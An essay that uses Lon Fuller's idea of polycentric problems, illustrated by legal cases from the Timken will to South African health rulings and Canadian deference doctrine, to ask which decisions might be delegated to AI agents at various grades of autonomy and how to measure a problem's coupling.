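# Polycentric problems as a test for what should not be delegated to AI

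## What makes a problem polycentric

A polycentric problem has interacting parts, so the right decision on one part depends on the decisions on the others. Dividing a budget among departments and assigning hospital beds are examples. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller brought the term into law to identify disputes he thought courts could not decide well. People can now delegate polycentric decisions to AI systems, and polycentricity might help them see which ones to keep for themselves. Whether it does depends on what makes a problem polycentric, which Fuller explained mostly through examples.

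Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, describes a wealthy woman named Timken who died in New York and left a valuable but varied collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which paintings each should get. Fuller points out that if the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. So nobody can decide where the Cézanne should go without knowing where the Renoir is going, or the reverse. When the judge remarked that the museums seemed to have a real problem, the lawyer for one of them replied that they were good friends and would work it out somehow.

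An example with invented numbers shows this dependence. It ignores the demand for equal shares and assumes that each picture should go wherever it adds more value. The Gallery values either the Renoir or the Cézanne at 10, but the pair at only 14, because the two would fill much the same gap in its collection. The Metropolitan values the Renoir at 7 and the Cézanne at 6, whatever else it owns. If the Renoir goes to the Gallery, the Cézanne adds 4 there and 6 at the Metropolitan, so it should go to the Metropolitan. If the Renoir goes to the Metropolitan, the Cézanne adds 10 at the Gallery, so it should go to the Gallery. The right place for each picture therefore depends on where the other goes. If the Gallery valued the pair at 20, the sum of their separate values, an executor could decide on each picture separately.

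Restoring the requirement of "equal shares" makes the decisions about the pictures depend on each other again, because whatever one museum gains must be offset by what the other receives. A shared limit can link decisions even when the value of one option doesn't affect the value of another. For example, if a hospital has one free bed, admitting one patient leaves no bed for the next.

Fuller asked whether adjudication could handle each of his examples. To adjudicate is to decide a dispute through a process that guarantees the parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Courts, arbitrators and administrative tribunals all do this. Even an impartial judge at a livestock show does not, because he can choose whether to listen to the farmers. In the case of the Timken pictures, Fuller thought neither museum would have a clear issue to argue about, and a judge would soon start mediating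 or use the old method of letting one side divide the collection and the other side choose.

Fuller's next, much larger example is a socialist government whose courts set all wages and prices. The courts would be too slow, but Fuller treats that as a lesser difficulty than the repercussions of each decision. A rise in the price of aluminium may alter the demand for thirty kinds of steel, twenty kinds of plastic, and various woods and other metals, and each of those changes has its own repercussions. These would also differ depending on whether the price rose by three cents a pound or by four or five. A furniture maker might notice nothing at three cents, but at five his customers might start asking for wood. The court is supposed to hear the affected parties before it decides, but whether he is one of them depends on its decision.

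Fuller calls the number of affected parties significant, but he considers it more fundamental that each form the award might take has different repercussions and may call for a new definition of who the parties are. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, come close to treating the number as the source of the trouble when they give his rule of thumb as one about many affected parties making judicial error more likely. The Timken will involved only two museums. Assigning the eleven players on a football team to positions, another of Fuller's examples, is polycentric because putting Jones in at quarterback affects the rest of the team differently from putting him in at left end. A ruling that a bank must refund the same overcharge to a million customers affects far more people, but no customer's refund affects any other's as long as the bank can pay them all.

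Fuller compares a polycentric problem to a spider web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern, and each crossing of strands is a separate centre from which tension spreads, hence "many-centred". Doubling the pull will probably produce a different pattern rather than just double every tension, most obviously if a weak strand snaps. The effects of a small decision may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a larger decision of the same kind. An official could work out the consequences of a one-cent rise and multiply by five only if effects always grew in proportion to their cause.

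Polycentricity is a matter of degree. Fuller thought that almost every case before a court has some polycentric elements, often hidden ones. He imagines an injured person suing a railway, and a court holding that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass at the crossing. Nothing may distinguish that crossing from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might cause more deaths, through blasting accidents for instance, than using warning signs alone. The ruling would then be a bad one for the line as a whole, though it appeared to concern only the rights of two parties, and a suit between one victim and one railway gives the court no way to see this. Fuller wants to know when the polycentric elements have become "so significant and predominant" that adjudication has reached its limits. He gives no way to measure that point, so any test for AI based on polycentricity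 has the same gap.

### Where the word comes from, and its other meaning

Fuller took the concept from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), by the chemist and social thinker Michael Polanyi. Nicholas Gruen describes Polanyi's illustration in *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo. Straight rods are fastened together at the joints to form a framework, the top joint is nailed up, and a weight is hung from the structure. The framework settles into a new shape on its own, but calculating that shape would mean working out how each rod strains every other, both directly and through all the rods between. Polanyi saw in this a practical method for problems too hard to calculate exactly. One finds the best adjustment at a single centre while treating the others as fixed, then does the same at the next centre, and keeps going round.

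A polycentric problem need not be insoluble, or even especially hard. But changing one thing at a time does not always lead to the best solution, as the invented museum figures show. With the Renoir at the Gallery and the Cézanne at the Metropolitan, the total value is 16. Moving only the Cézanne lowers it to 14, and moving only the Renoir lowers it to 13, so someone who reconsiders one picture at a time will stop there, even though swapping the two would raise the total to 17. Paul Frijters made a similar complaint in the comments at Club Troppo, where he wrote that social systems do react to changes, but not always for the better.

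Polanyi and Fuller also drew different conclusions from the concept. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs, 1997) describes Polanyi's view that some social tasks could be managed, if at all, only through the mutual adjustment of independent people. Fuller instead named two suitable methods for polycentric problems, contract and what he called managerial direction, in which someone with authority arranges all the parts together.

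Readers who know the word from political science will probably know it in another sense. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, also credits Polanyi with the term, but uses it for a political system with many centres of decision making that are formally independent of one another. He had in mind American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts overlap. Reformers of the 1960s called this chaos and wanted to merge the units. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom disagreed, and their team compared police services. According to Aligica and Tarko, areas with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones.

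Polycentric governance is a way of distributing authority, whereas a problem is polycentric when the parts of the decision depend on one another, whoever makes it. A hospital manager who assigns all the beds faces a polycentric problem without sharing authority with anyone, while twenty village councils that each mend their own benches have polycentric governance but few if any polycentric problems. The two senses are sometimes mixed in the literature. Aligica and Tarko, for instance, describe Fuller's disputes as involving many "decision centers", but a centre in Fuller's web need not be a decision-maker and can be a painting or the price of steel.

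### Agents, delegation and four grades of autonomy

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the companies building them stress different properties. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Here, an AI agent means an AI system that takes actions towards a goal and does not only answer questions.

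Delegation means giving an AI the authority to make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it a little more narrowly, as a transfer of authority to execute a task. In practice, executing a task is hard to separate from making decisions, because agents work from vague instructions and have to fill in the rest. For example, an agent told to sort out the staff rota will also decide who works at Christmas.

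*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that delegating a job involves both breaking it into pieces and assigning responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Interdependence is not listed separately. The closest characteristic is complexity, which the paper connects with the number of sub-steps and the sophistication of the reasoning, but a task can have a thousand steps that don't affect one another.

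Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person approving each decision. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. Four grades are enough to discuss polycentric problems, and a hospital's beds can illustrate them:

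1. The AI advises. It estimates how long a patient is likely to stay, say, and the bed manager works out the allocation.
2. The AI proposes options. It draws up several complete allocations, and the manager picks one or rejects them all.
3. The AI acts within set bounds. It assigns beds itself, but must ask before it does certain things, such as moving anyone out of intensive care.
4. The AI acts alone. It assigns every bed without asking, and staff can only watch, or switch it off.

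*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator level matches the AI that advises, and the observer level matches the AI that acts alone. An AI within set bounds is close to the approver level, where the agent stops at consequential actions and at obstacles it cannot get past. The two scales match less well in the middle, because the paper sorts by how closely person and agent work together, while the four grades sort by who makes the decision.

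The middle grades of delegation are harder to run than they look because the parts of a polycentric problem interact. A manager who likes the second proposed allocation except for one patient cannot simply move that patient, since the other placements may have been right only with her where she was. Feng and colleagues leave open a version of this problem, how an agent should respond when a user's change sets off a cascade of further changes. Bounds on the agent's actions have a similar weakness, since a rule that allows any single small transfer between wards does little to limit the effects of that transfer elsewhere.

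Giving polycentric problems to AI agents raises two questions. The first is whether the quality of an AI's decisions declines in a predictable way as the interactions become more numerous and stronger. Researchers can test this experimentally, at least where there is an agreed standard for a good decision. The second is whether polycentricity should limit which of the four grades of authority an agent may have.

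Bad results in answer to the first question would not automatically mean keeping the AI at a low grade of autonomy, because people may do even worse on the same problem and some bad decisions are easy to reverse. Feng and colleagues allow that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. By that reasoning, a dense web of interactions would sometimes justify more autonomy, the opposite of what a reader of Fuller might expect.

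Good results would not be enough to justify delegation either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and may have good reason to. An AI given the museum figures would immediately find the division worth 17. The museums could accept the arithmetic and still object that Mrs Timken had asked for equal shares, that nobody had agreed to interpret this as the highest total, and that two institutions on good terms were entitled to work it out between themselves.

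## Fuller's argument against courts deciding polycentric disputes

The idea that polycentricity should limit what an AI may decide comes from an argument about judges, which lawyers have been testing for more than sixty years. Fuller circulated the first version to a discussion group at Harvard Law School in 1957, expanded it for his jurisprudence course in 1959 and revised it in 1961. It wasn't published until 1978, but many lawyers knew it long before then. *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (Allison, 1994) reports that Fuller distributed the paper widely, discussed it in letters to prominent academics, and had an influence in both England and North America.

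The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What sets adjudication apart is how the affected party takes part in the decision, through a guaranteed chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments.
2. A task suits adjudication only if taking part in this way keeps its meaning.
3. In a highly polycentric dispute it loses its meaning, because there is no clear issue to argue about and many of the people affected are absent.
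4. Highly polycentric disputes therefore lie beyond the proper limits of adjudication.

The guarantee matters because a litigant has no other way to influence the decision. Someone negotiating a contract can refuse to sign, and a citizen can vote, whether or not anyone listens to their reasons. Fuller observes that we don't condemn a voter for sleeping through a political broadcast as we would a judge for sleeping through counsel's arguments. If a judge's decision didn't try to answer the arguments, the hearing would be a farce. Courts therefore carry what he calls a "burden of rationality" that markets and elections do not. A farmer who trades spare potatoes for onions can defend the bargain by saying it was good for both sides, and would be puzzled if asked to defend it on general grounds, but people expect a judge to defend a decision on such grounds.

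A claim of right also needs a principle to test it against. "Give me that!" may be begging or a threat, but "I have a right to it" implies a standard. In the case of the Timken pictures, no standard determines which museum should have the Renoir, so each museum can only explain what it would like. In *A Process Perspective on Judicial Review*, a modern defence of Fuller, Henderson (2014) argues that when courts try to solve polycentric problems under vague standards of fairness, litigants become supplicants who can no longer insist on a result. He recalls Fuller's example of an employee who has no rule to support his request for a pay rise and can only appeal to his family's needs.

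The loss of meaning in the third premise can therefore happen in two ways. Some affected parties are not in court, such as the furniture maker whose customers start asking for wood when aluminium gets more expensive. Others, such as the museums, are in court with lawyers but still have little that they could prove.

### How courts go wrong

Fuller did not expect judges always to recognise the limit, and he described three things that can happen when they go past it. First, the ruling may prove unworkable, so that people ignore it or the court withdraws or modifies it, sometimes repeatedly (summarised in Mbazira, 2008, *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights*). Second, the judge may depart from proper procedure, for instance by consulting people who are not parties or guessing at facts that nobody has proved. Third, the judge may recast the problem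 as one that a court knows how to handle. Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity – A Fatal Objection to the Adjudication of Environmental Rights?*, counts four failures because he lists consulting outsiders and assuming facts separately.

A judge dividing the Timken pictures could fail in any of these ways. She might award the paintings one at a time, only for the museums to trade half of them among themselves within a year. She might privately consult a few curators. Or she might ask which museum Mrs Timken had promised the Renoir, a question witnesses could answer but one that has little to do with dividing the collection well.

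The railway underpass is a less obvious example of a polycentric dispute, because the judge seems to be deciding an ordinary case. The problem appears when the next victim sues over an identical crossing. If the first ruling binds, the railway must build underpasses along the whole line, even though no court has weighed the risks of building them against the lives they would save.

Fuller thought the limits of adjudication depend heavily on how later courts treat the first ruling. If they read precedents liberally and reformulate them as unforeseen problems arise, courts can accommodate hidden polycentric elements from one case to the next. For example, a later court that heard evidence about blasting deaths could confine the duty to the busiest crossings. If judges read precedents literally, they can't adjust in this way, and Fuller would draw the limits more tightly. The limits can therefore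 differ for the same dispute, depending on how well the court can correct itself. Fuller's critics might have made more use of this passage.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Critics have mostly not challenged Fuller's definition of adjudication, though it is weaker than it looks. Henderson starts from the fact that the American legal system promises litigants this kind of participation, rather than from first principles, and asks how courts can keep the promise. A different legal system could promise something looser, and Mbazira thinks constitutional litigation already does. He argues that Fuller had private lawsuits in mind, where the court tries to restore one injured person to their earlier position, whereas constitutional courts now rule on the treatment of whole populations.

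Such courts can also bring in more of the people affected. South Africa's constitution lets people sue on behalf of a class or in the public interest, and judges can send notices to third parties. Mukherjee's thesis on social rights describes "complex remedies", through which judges involve civil society groups, public authorities and others beyond the original litigants. Mbazira also recommends an arbitration board of the kind Fuller discussed for wage disputes, with a neutral chairman, one member chosen by the employer and one by the union. The board both negotiates and decides, so it can learn about repercussions that neither side would have raised in an adversarial hearing.

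These devices partly answer the third premise. They help when the absent people are identifiable and have someone to speak for them, as employees with a union do. They help less in Fuller's example of aluminium prices, where each possible ruling affects a different set of people. Adding participants also doesn't give the court a clear issue to decide, since ten museums would find it no easier than two to say what entitled them to the Renoir.

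A broader objection is that polycentricity is pervasive. Allison argues that polycentric disputes are more common, at least in administrative law, than Fuller or his followers recognised. The British legal scholar Jeff King made the same argument in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), using tax law as his main example. Courts routinely interpret tax statutes, and their rulings alter taxpayers' behaviour and the revenue available for everything else, yet few people think judges should therefore stay out of tax cases. Theil points to precedent, which binds many people who had no chance to influence the case that set it. Mbazira adds that an order in a criminal trial may force the prosecuting authority to hire more investigators and find the money to pay them.

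Some of these examples show only that a ruling affects many people. In another of Mbazira's cases, a ruling on one attorney's right to privacy may settle the position of thousands of other attorneys, but the right answer for one attorney need not depend on the right answer for the next. The same is true of the bank customers owed a refund. The extra investigators are a better example, since their salaries come out of a limited budget. Theil takes the objection too far when he says that, on some level, everything in the world is causally connected. If that were enough to make a decision polycentric, the term would apply to every decision.

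Fuller had already conceded most of this by making the question one of degree. The pervasiveness objection therefore does not refute his premises, but it makes his argument depend heavily on the word "highly" in the third premise.

Fuller set no threshold for how polycentric a dispute must be before courts should leave it alone, so people can invoke polycentricity when they already want judges to stay out and ignore it otherwise. Theil asks why it is raised more over human rights and the environment than over tax and private law. He was writing shortly after the Hague District Court, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25% from their 1990 level by 2020. Many saw the ruling as a court taking over a complex policy choice. Theil notes that a leading English textbook, by Mark Elliott and Robert Thomas, also uses the concept to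 support judicial deference, especially on the allocation of resources. Selective use does not show that the argument is wrong, because a consistent follower of Fuller could apply it to tax as well, but it suggests that something other than the degree of polycentricity has been deciding which disputes are called polycentric.

Theil's most damaging objection is that polycentricity is a problem for every decision-maker, not only courts. Legislatures and managers also cause unintended effects, guess at facts, and force new problems into familiar patterns. Mbazira points out that poor and politically unorganised people often struggle to make themselves heard in a legislature, and that officials usually write policy in the abstract, while a court hears from an actual person the policy has failed. He borrows Richard Epstein's analogy of an auditor who can't correct every abuse in a department's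 purchasing but can still challenge the $5,000 coffee pot. Theil finds no clear evidence that courts handle polycentric questions worse than the alternatives.

This is a strong reply to the claim that courts make bad decisions, because Fuller gave vivid examples but did not compare courts with other decision-makers. It is weaker against the claim about participation. A manager who allocates hospital beds never promised each patient a hearing, so she breaks no promise by deciding without one. Fuller could therefore consistently hold that judges should leave such problems to managerial direction or contract, even if a manager was no better than a judge at foreseeing the consequences. This will not satisfy someone who cares only about good outcomes and wants to know whether a judge or a manager would allocate more beds correctly.

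*Brown v Board of Education* (1954) is Theil's main counterexample. On its face the case concerned only whether certain Black children could enrol in segregated schools, but the United States Supreme Court's ruling made every state law requiring segregated public schools unconstitutional. Theil concludes that the court reached a morally sound result on an issue he regards as polycentric, and that the institutions Fuller preferred had failed the children. Many of the states concerned kept Black citizens from voting, so sending the children back to the legislature would have meant sending them to the people who had excluded them. Bargaining was no better, because contract works badly between parties of very unequal power.

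Theil's second conclusion is persuasive, but his first depends on which part of *Brown* we consider. Whether a state may separate pupils by race is a question of principle with enormous effects, but one child's right not to be segregated does not change when another child has the same right. Both sides could argue about that question, and did. Deciding how to desegregate a school district is more polycentric, because moving pupils changes the demand for buildings, buses and teachers elsewhere. In a second ruling in 1955, the Supreme Court left that work to local school authorities and lower courts, and many Southern districts stayed segregated for years. Political resistance explains much of the delay, which is therefore poor evidence for Fuller. But *Brown* is also weaker evidence against him than Theil supposes, since the part the court decided best was the least polycentric.

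### Dialysis and nevirapine in South Africa

South African judges could not avoid the problem by declining to hear such cases. The 1996 constitution gives people enforceable rights of access to housing and health care, within the state's available resources, so the Constitutional Court had to deal with scarcity almost at once.

Thiagraj Soobramoney was an unemployed, diabetic man of 41 who had heart disease and had suffered a stroke. *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (Chaskalson, 1997) recounts that his kidneys had also failed and that regular dialysis could prolong his life but not cure him. The state hospital in Durban could treat only a limited number of people. According to *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health (Kwazulu-Natal)*, a case summary from the human rights network ESCR-Net, the hospital's policy was to admit patients it could cure quickly and those with chronic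 kidney failure who were eligible for a transplant. Soobramoney did not qualify. In court, he relied on his right to life and on the constitutional rule that no one may be refused emergency treatment.

The court ruled against Soobramoney, and its reasoning is close to Fuller's. If the hospital had to treat him, it would have to treat everyone in the same position. Dialysis twice a week cost about R60,000 per patient a year. Treating more people would mean paying staff overtime or hiring extra shifts, and putting more strain on machines that were already showing wear. The money would come from other health needs, and the people with those needs were not in court. Chaskalson wrote that a court should be slow to interfere with rational decisions that political bodies and medical authorities had made in good faith.

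In Fuller's terms, the court recast the problem by asking whether the hospital had a rational policy and had applied it honestly, rather than who should have the next place on a dialysis machine. Fuller lists recasting among the ways that adjudication goes wrong, but it is hard to see what else the judges could sensibly have done, since they had no way to compare Soobramoney with patients they had never heard of. Still, it disadvantaged him, because his strongest argument, that he would die without treatment, had little bearing on the question the court chose to answer.

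Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, thought the judgment would cause problems if later courts followed it. One danger is clear from its reasoning, since almost any claim on public money can be met with the reply that others would have to receive the same and the budget would suffer. A court that always accepted this reply would leave the constitutional rights to health care and housing with very little content.

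The court did not always accept the argument. In *Government v Grootboom* (2000), a case about people living in intolerable conditions without adequate housing, it refused to define a minimum that the state owed everyone. Some people needed land, others land and a house, and others financial help, and the court said it lacked the information to set a single standard. But it held that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for those in desperate need. Mbazira reports that the government then adopted an emergency housing policy and acknowledged that this was a response to the ruling.

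In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the Treatment Action Campaign and other civil society groups challenged the South African government's restrictions on nevirapine, a drug it had chosen to reduce the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies at birth. The Constitutional Court of South Africa explains that public hospitals outside a set of pilot sites could not offer the drug. The judges acknowledged that courts are ill-suited to issues where their orders could have many social and economic consequences for the community, but they ruled against the government. According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, they ordered it to make nevirapine available in hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors, and take reasonable measures to extend testing and counselling across the public sector.

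Fuller would have predicted that the judgment would be hard to carry out, but a special adviser to the health minister told the Mail & Guardian that it was "workable". She spoke before the minister had studied it, so her remark is evidence only that the government saw no immediate obstacle.

The two health cases are easier to reconcile if one asks how strongly the claims interacted, not only whether a ruling affects the health budget. Each patient on dialysis used machine time that another patient could have had, several times a week, indefinitely. Nevirapine's manufacturer had offered the drug to the government free for five years, and treatment was short. The court's order was firmest for hospitals that already had testing and counselling, where giving the drug to one mother took almost nothing from the next. Extending those services elsewhere would use staff and money, and there the court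 asked only for "reasonable measures".

Henderson's argument helps to identify a drawback of the reasonableness test. The test lets a court rule without deciding the whole allocation, but someone who wants a house can show only that the state's programme is defective, not that the constitution entitles them to a house. Mbazira records the complaint that the court's judgments have not turned rights on paper into goods and services for most poor South Africans, but he does not think courts should withdraw. He quotes the same court in *August v Electoral Commission* (1999), a case about prisoners' right to vote, where it refused to deny "strong actual claims" because of hypothetical claims by other people.

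### Polycentricity as a reason for deference in Canada

Canadian courts instead used the idea to decide how closely a judge should examine a decision that a tribunal or official had already made. A judge applying the correctness standard can substitute her own answer, while a judge applying the reasonableness standard defers, which means she accepts the existing decision unless it is unreasonable.

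In *Pushpanathan v Canada* (1998), a refugee case, Justice Michel Bastarache set out how courts should decide how far to defer to a tribunal. *After the Revolution* (Lahey and Ginn, 2002) lists the four factors in this "pragmatic and functional" analysis: whether the statute contained a clause restricting judicial review, how expert the tribunal was compared with the court, what the statute was for, and what kind of question was at issue. Polycentricity was considered as part of the statute's purpose. If a legislature had set up a body to balance many interests at once, and not mainly to settle the rights of opposing parties, that counted in favour of deference. Fuller's argument against courts deciding polycentric disputes thus became a reason for courts to defer to the bodies that did decide them. This did not help the government in *Pushpanathan* itself, because the refugee board was ruling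 on an individual's rights, not balancing constituencies. The court reviewed the board's legal conclusion for correctness.

Lahey and Ginn then examined about 275 lower-court decisions, made between June 1998 and January 2002, to see how judges used the doctrine. They describe the four-factor analysis as, at best, a set of guidelines, with results driven overwhelmingly by the circumstances of each case. They openly doubted that such complex and fluid doctrine could give much guidance. Their criticism covers the whole analysis, so it doesn't show that polycentricity was harder to apply than expertise. But polycentricity comes in degrees, with no threshold and no fixed weight against the other factors, so it was unlikely to make outcomes more predictable.

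In *Dunsmuir v New Brunswick* (2008), the Supreme Court tried to simplify matters by merging two deferential standards into one reasonableness standard and telling judges they need not go through every factor if earlier cases had settled the point. But it kept the tribunal's purpose as a factor, so a lawyer could still argue that the tribunal deserved deference because its work was polycentric.

The Supreme Court of Canada closed that route in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his certificate of citizenship. The court found her decision unreasonable and used the case to replace the method for choosing a standard of review. Judges now presume that reasonableness applies unless the legislature has specified another standard or provided for an appeal to the courts, or the case raises certain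 legal questions on which the rule of law requires a single final answer.

The court dropped the contextual inquiry into which standard to apply, and with it the role polycentricity had played there. The inquiry had proved "unwieldy" and gave judges little guidance, and arguments about the standard were overshadowing the merits of cases, which undermined access to justice. These practical reasons do not depend on Fuller being wrong, or on courts being as good as specialised tribunals at balancing many interests. The tribunal's relative expertise also no longer affects the choice of standard, though a judge may still consider it when deciding whether a decision was reasonable.

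Courts still defer to most polycentric decisions by Canadian tribunals, but now because the legislature gave the decision to that tribunal. If a statute provides a general right of appeal, a court will review the tribunal's interpretation of the law for correctness. This applies even to a securities commission, which may have to balance the interests of investors, companies and markets. Before *Vavilov*, the commission could have argued that the nature of its task called for more restraint from the court. The new rule is somewhat less sensitive to the nature of the problem, but judges can apply it quickly.

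### King's five factors

In *Judging Social Rights*, King (2012) defends constitutional social rights and wants courts to enforce them in small steps. He would keep polycentricity as one consideration among others. Five factors can reduce its weight: the judicial mandate, the degree of polycentricity, the court's access to information, its competence relative to other bodies, and the flexibility of its remedies. The two South African health cases show how these factors might work.

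| Factor | When it weakens the objection | Soobramoney | Treatment Action Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial mandate | The law tells courts to decide such matters | The constitution protects access to health care, within available resources | The same |
| Degree | The interactions are few or weak | Strong: patients compete for the same machines | Weaker: the drug is free, though counselling is not |
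| Access to information | The court can learn about the likely effects | It knows the costs, but not the other patients' cases | Campaigners bring evidence on behalf of many women |
| Relative competency | No other body is clearly better placed | Doctors already apply an admission policy | The government's restrictions prevent doctors from prescribing the drug |
| Flexibility of remedies | The order leaves room for adjustment | He needs regular dialysis, and half of it would not do | The government may change its policy if it finds an equally good or better method |

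On this reading, the court had good reason to hold back in the dialysis case and to intervene over nevirapine, even though its mandate was the same in both. The mandate explains more in King's tax example, where a legislature passes a tax statute and gives courts the job of interpreting it. A judge can then hardly refuse to rule because the ruling will have repercussions. The argument from flexible remedies builds on Fuller's own remark about precedent, since a court that can revise its orders as their effects appear does not need to foresee every effect at the start.

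King's factors are less open to the charge of selectivity than Fuller's account, because under them anyone who invokes polycentricity has to explain why it matters more in this dispute than in an ordinary tax appeal. But like the Canadian analysis, they don't specify how much each factor should count, so two judges could agree on how every factor applies and still disagree about the result. King's preference for small steps limits the damage from a wrong decision but doesn't make decisions more predictable.

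Of the five factors, only the degree of polycentricity describes the dispute itself. The others depend on the court: its legal instructions, what it can find out, who else could decide, and how easily it can change course. A dispute that one court can't manage may therefore be manageable for another that has better evidence and can revise its orders.

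## How to tell how polycentric a problem is

The failures Fuller described, such as a ruling nobody can carry out, appear only after a court has decided. A hospital or city that wants to use polycentricity to limit an AI agent has to judge how polycentric a problem is before it delegates the decision. The degree depends on coupling, meaning the strength and number of the interactions between the problem's parts. People easily confuse coupling with other things that make decisions hard.

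Suppose a city can fund two of three projects: a bus route (A), worth 6 on its own; a cycle path along the same road (B), worth 5; and secure bicycle parking at the station (C), worth 4. Many people would use only one of A and B, so the two together are worth 4 less than the sum of their separate values. The parking makes the cycle path more useful, so B and C together are worth 3 more than their sum. A and C do not affect each other's value.

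| Pair | Sum of separate values | Interaction | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | −4 | 7 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | 9 | +3 | 12 |

An official who scores the projects separately will fund A and B, the worst pair, because the separate scores rank all three pairs in reverse order. Suppose the planners then extend the bus route to the station, so that A and C also gain 3 together. That pair is now worth 13, and the city should fund it instead of B and C. B loses its place even though its own value and its interactions with A and C haven't changed.

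The limit on money matters here too. If the city could afford all three projects, it should fund them all, because each adds something whichever others go ahead. Before the change to the bus route, B adds 5 alone, 1 if the city has already funded A, and 4 if it has funded both A and C. These interactions change how much B is worth, but not whether the city should fund it. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) defines a stronger kind of interaction, in which one part "sign-depends" on another if changing the second can stop a change to the first from being an improvement. For example, if each project cost 3, the cycle path would be worth building on its own but not once the bus route was running. This is closer to what Fuller had in mind, and an estimate of polycentricity should focus mainly on such interactions.

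### Other kinds of difficulty

The city's problem is polycentric even though it has only three parts, the city knows all the figures, nothing depends on chance, and everyone accepts the same scale of value. Large size, disputed facts, uncertainty and disagreement over values can also each occur without coupling. The bank that owed a million customers a refund had a large problem but not a coupled one. A court that has to find out which of two drivers ran a red light may hear conflicting witnesses, but it has only one question to answer. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay today is uncertain about tomorrow's rain, and a town deciding whether to keep a statue of a slave trader may agree on every fact about him and still be bitterly divided over values, but each faces a single yes-or-no decision.

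*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the best-known account of hard public problems, combines several of these. In it, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber called problems such as street crime "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive statement, planners never know when they have finished, solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and every serious attempt has consequences that nobody can fully undo. Rittel and Webber add that each wicked problem may be a symptom of another, which is a form of coupling. But a problem can be polycentric without being wicked, since the three projects have a definitive statement and a best answer that anyone can check. The statue has several features of a wicked problem but hardly any coupling.

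A city that confuses these difficulties could restrict AI's role in the wrong decisions. It might refuse AI's help with the three projects because they are "complex", though the work may only be arithmetic. It might also let AI decide what to do with the statue because only one decision is involved, even though that decision involves a conflict of values.

### Counting interactions

Three projects make three pairs, while twenty make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible subsets. If projects interact only in pairs, an official can work out the value of any subset from 210 numbers, made up of 20 separate values and 190 interactions. The official could collect that many, though with difficulty. If projects also interact in threes, there could be as many as 1,140 more numbers to collect.

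Even with the numbers, the best subset can be hard to find. A computer can check a million subsets quickly, but each extra project doubles the count, and 60 projects have more than a billion billion subsets. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, showed how much it helps to be able to judge the parts separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can work on one dial at a time and needs only about five hundred.

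A natural first measure of coupling is the density of a graph that has a dot for each part and a line between each pair that interacts. Density is the share of possible lines that are present. In the city example, it rises from two out of three to three out of three when the bus route reaches the station. One would expect problems with denser graphs to be harder, but density counts a loss of 4 the same as a loss of 0.1 and doesn't reflect how the lines are arranged.

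The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets researchers adjust how much the parts of a system interact. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) used it to study how antibodies improve through mutation. N is the number of parts, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution. If each part has two possible states and K is 2, each part has eight possible contributions, one for every combination of its own state and the states of the two others. The model draws each possible contribution at random, then combines the parts' contributions to give the value of the whole.

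The model predicts what happens when someone changes one part at a time and keeps only the changes that help, which is roughly Polanyi's practical method. When K is 0, the best setting for each part doesn't depend on the others, so this method always reaches the single best solution. As K rises, the landscape develops many local peaks, where no single change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. The museum division worth 16 was a local peak. When every part affects every other, 20 yes-or-no parts have about 50,000 local peaks on average. As K increases, someone using this method also stops after fewer changes, usually with a result worse than the best available.

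Kauffman and Weinberger inferred K for antibodies rather than measuring it in real ones. They knew that an antibody typically takes six to eight mutational steps to mature, and found that K had to be about 40 for the model to match. This method is reasonable for antibodies, but a city can't infer how coupled its budget is from a search it hasn't made yet. It could instead count how many other projects each project interacts with and take the average.

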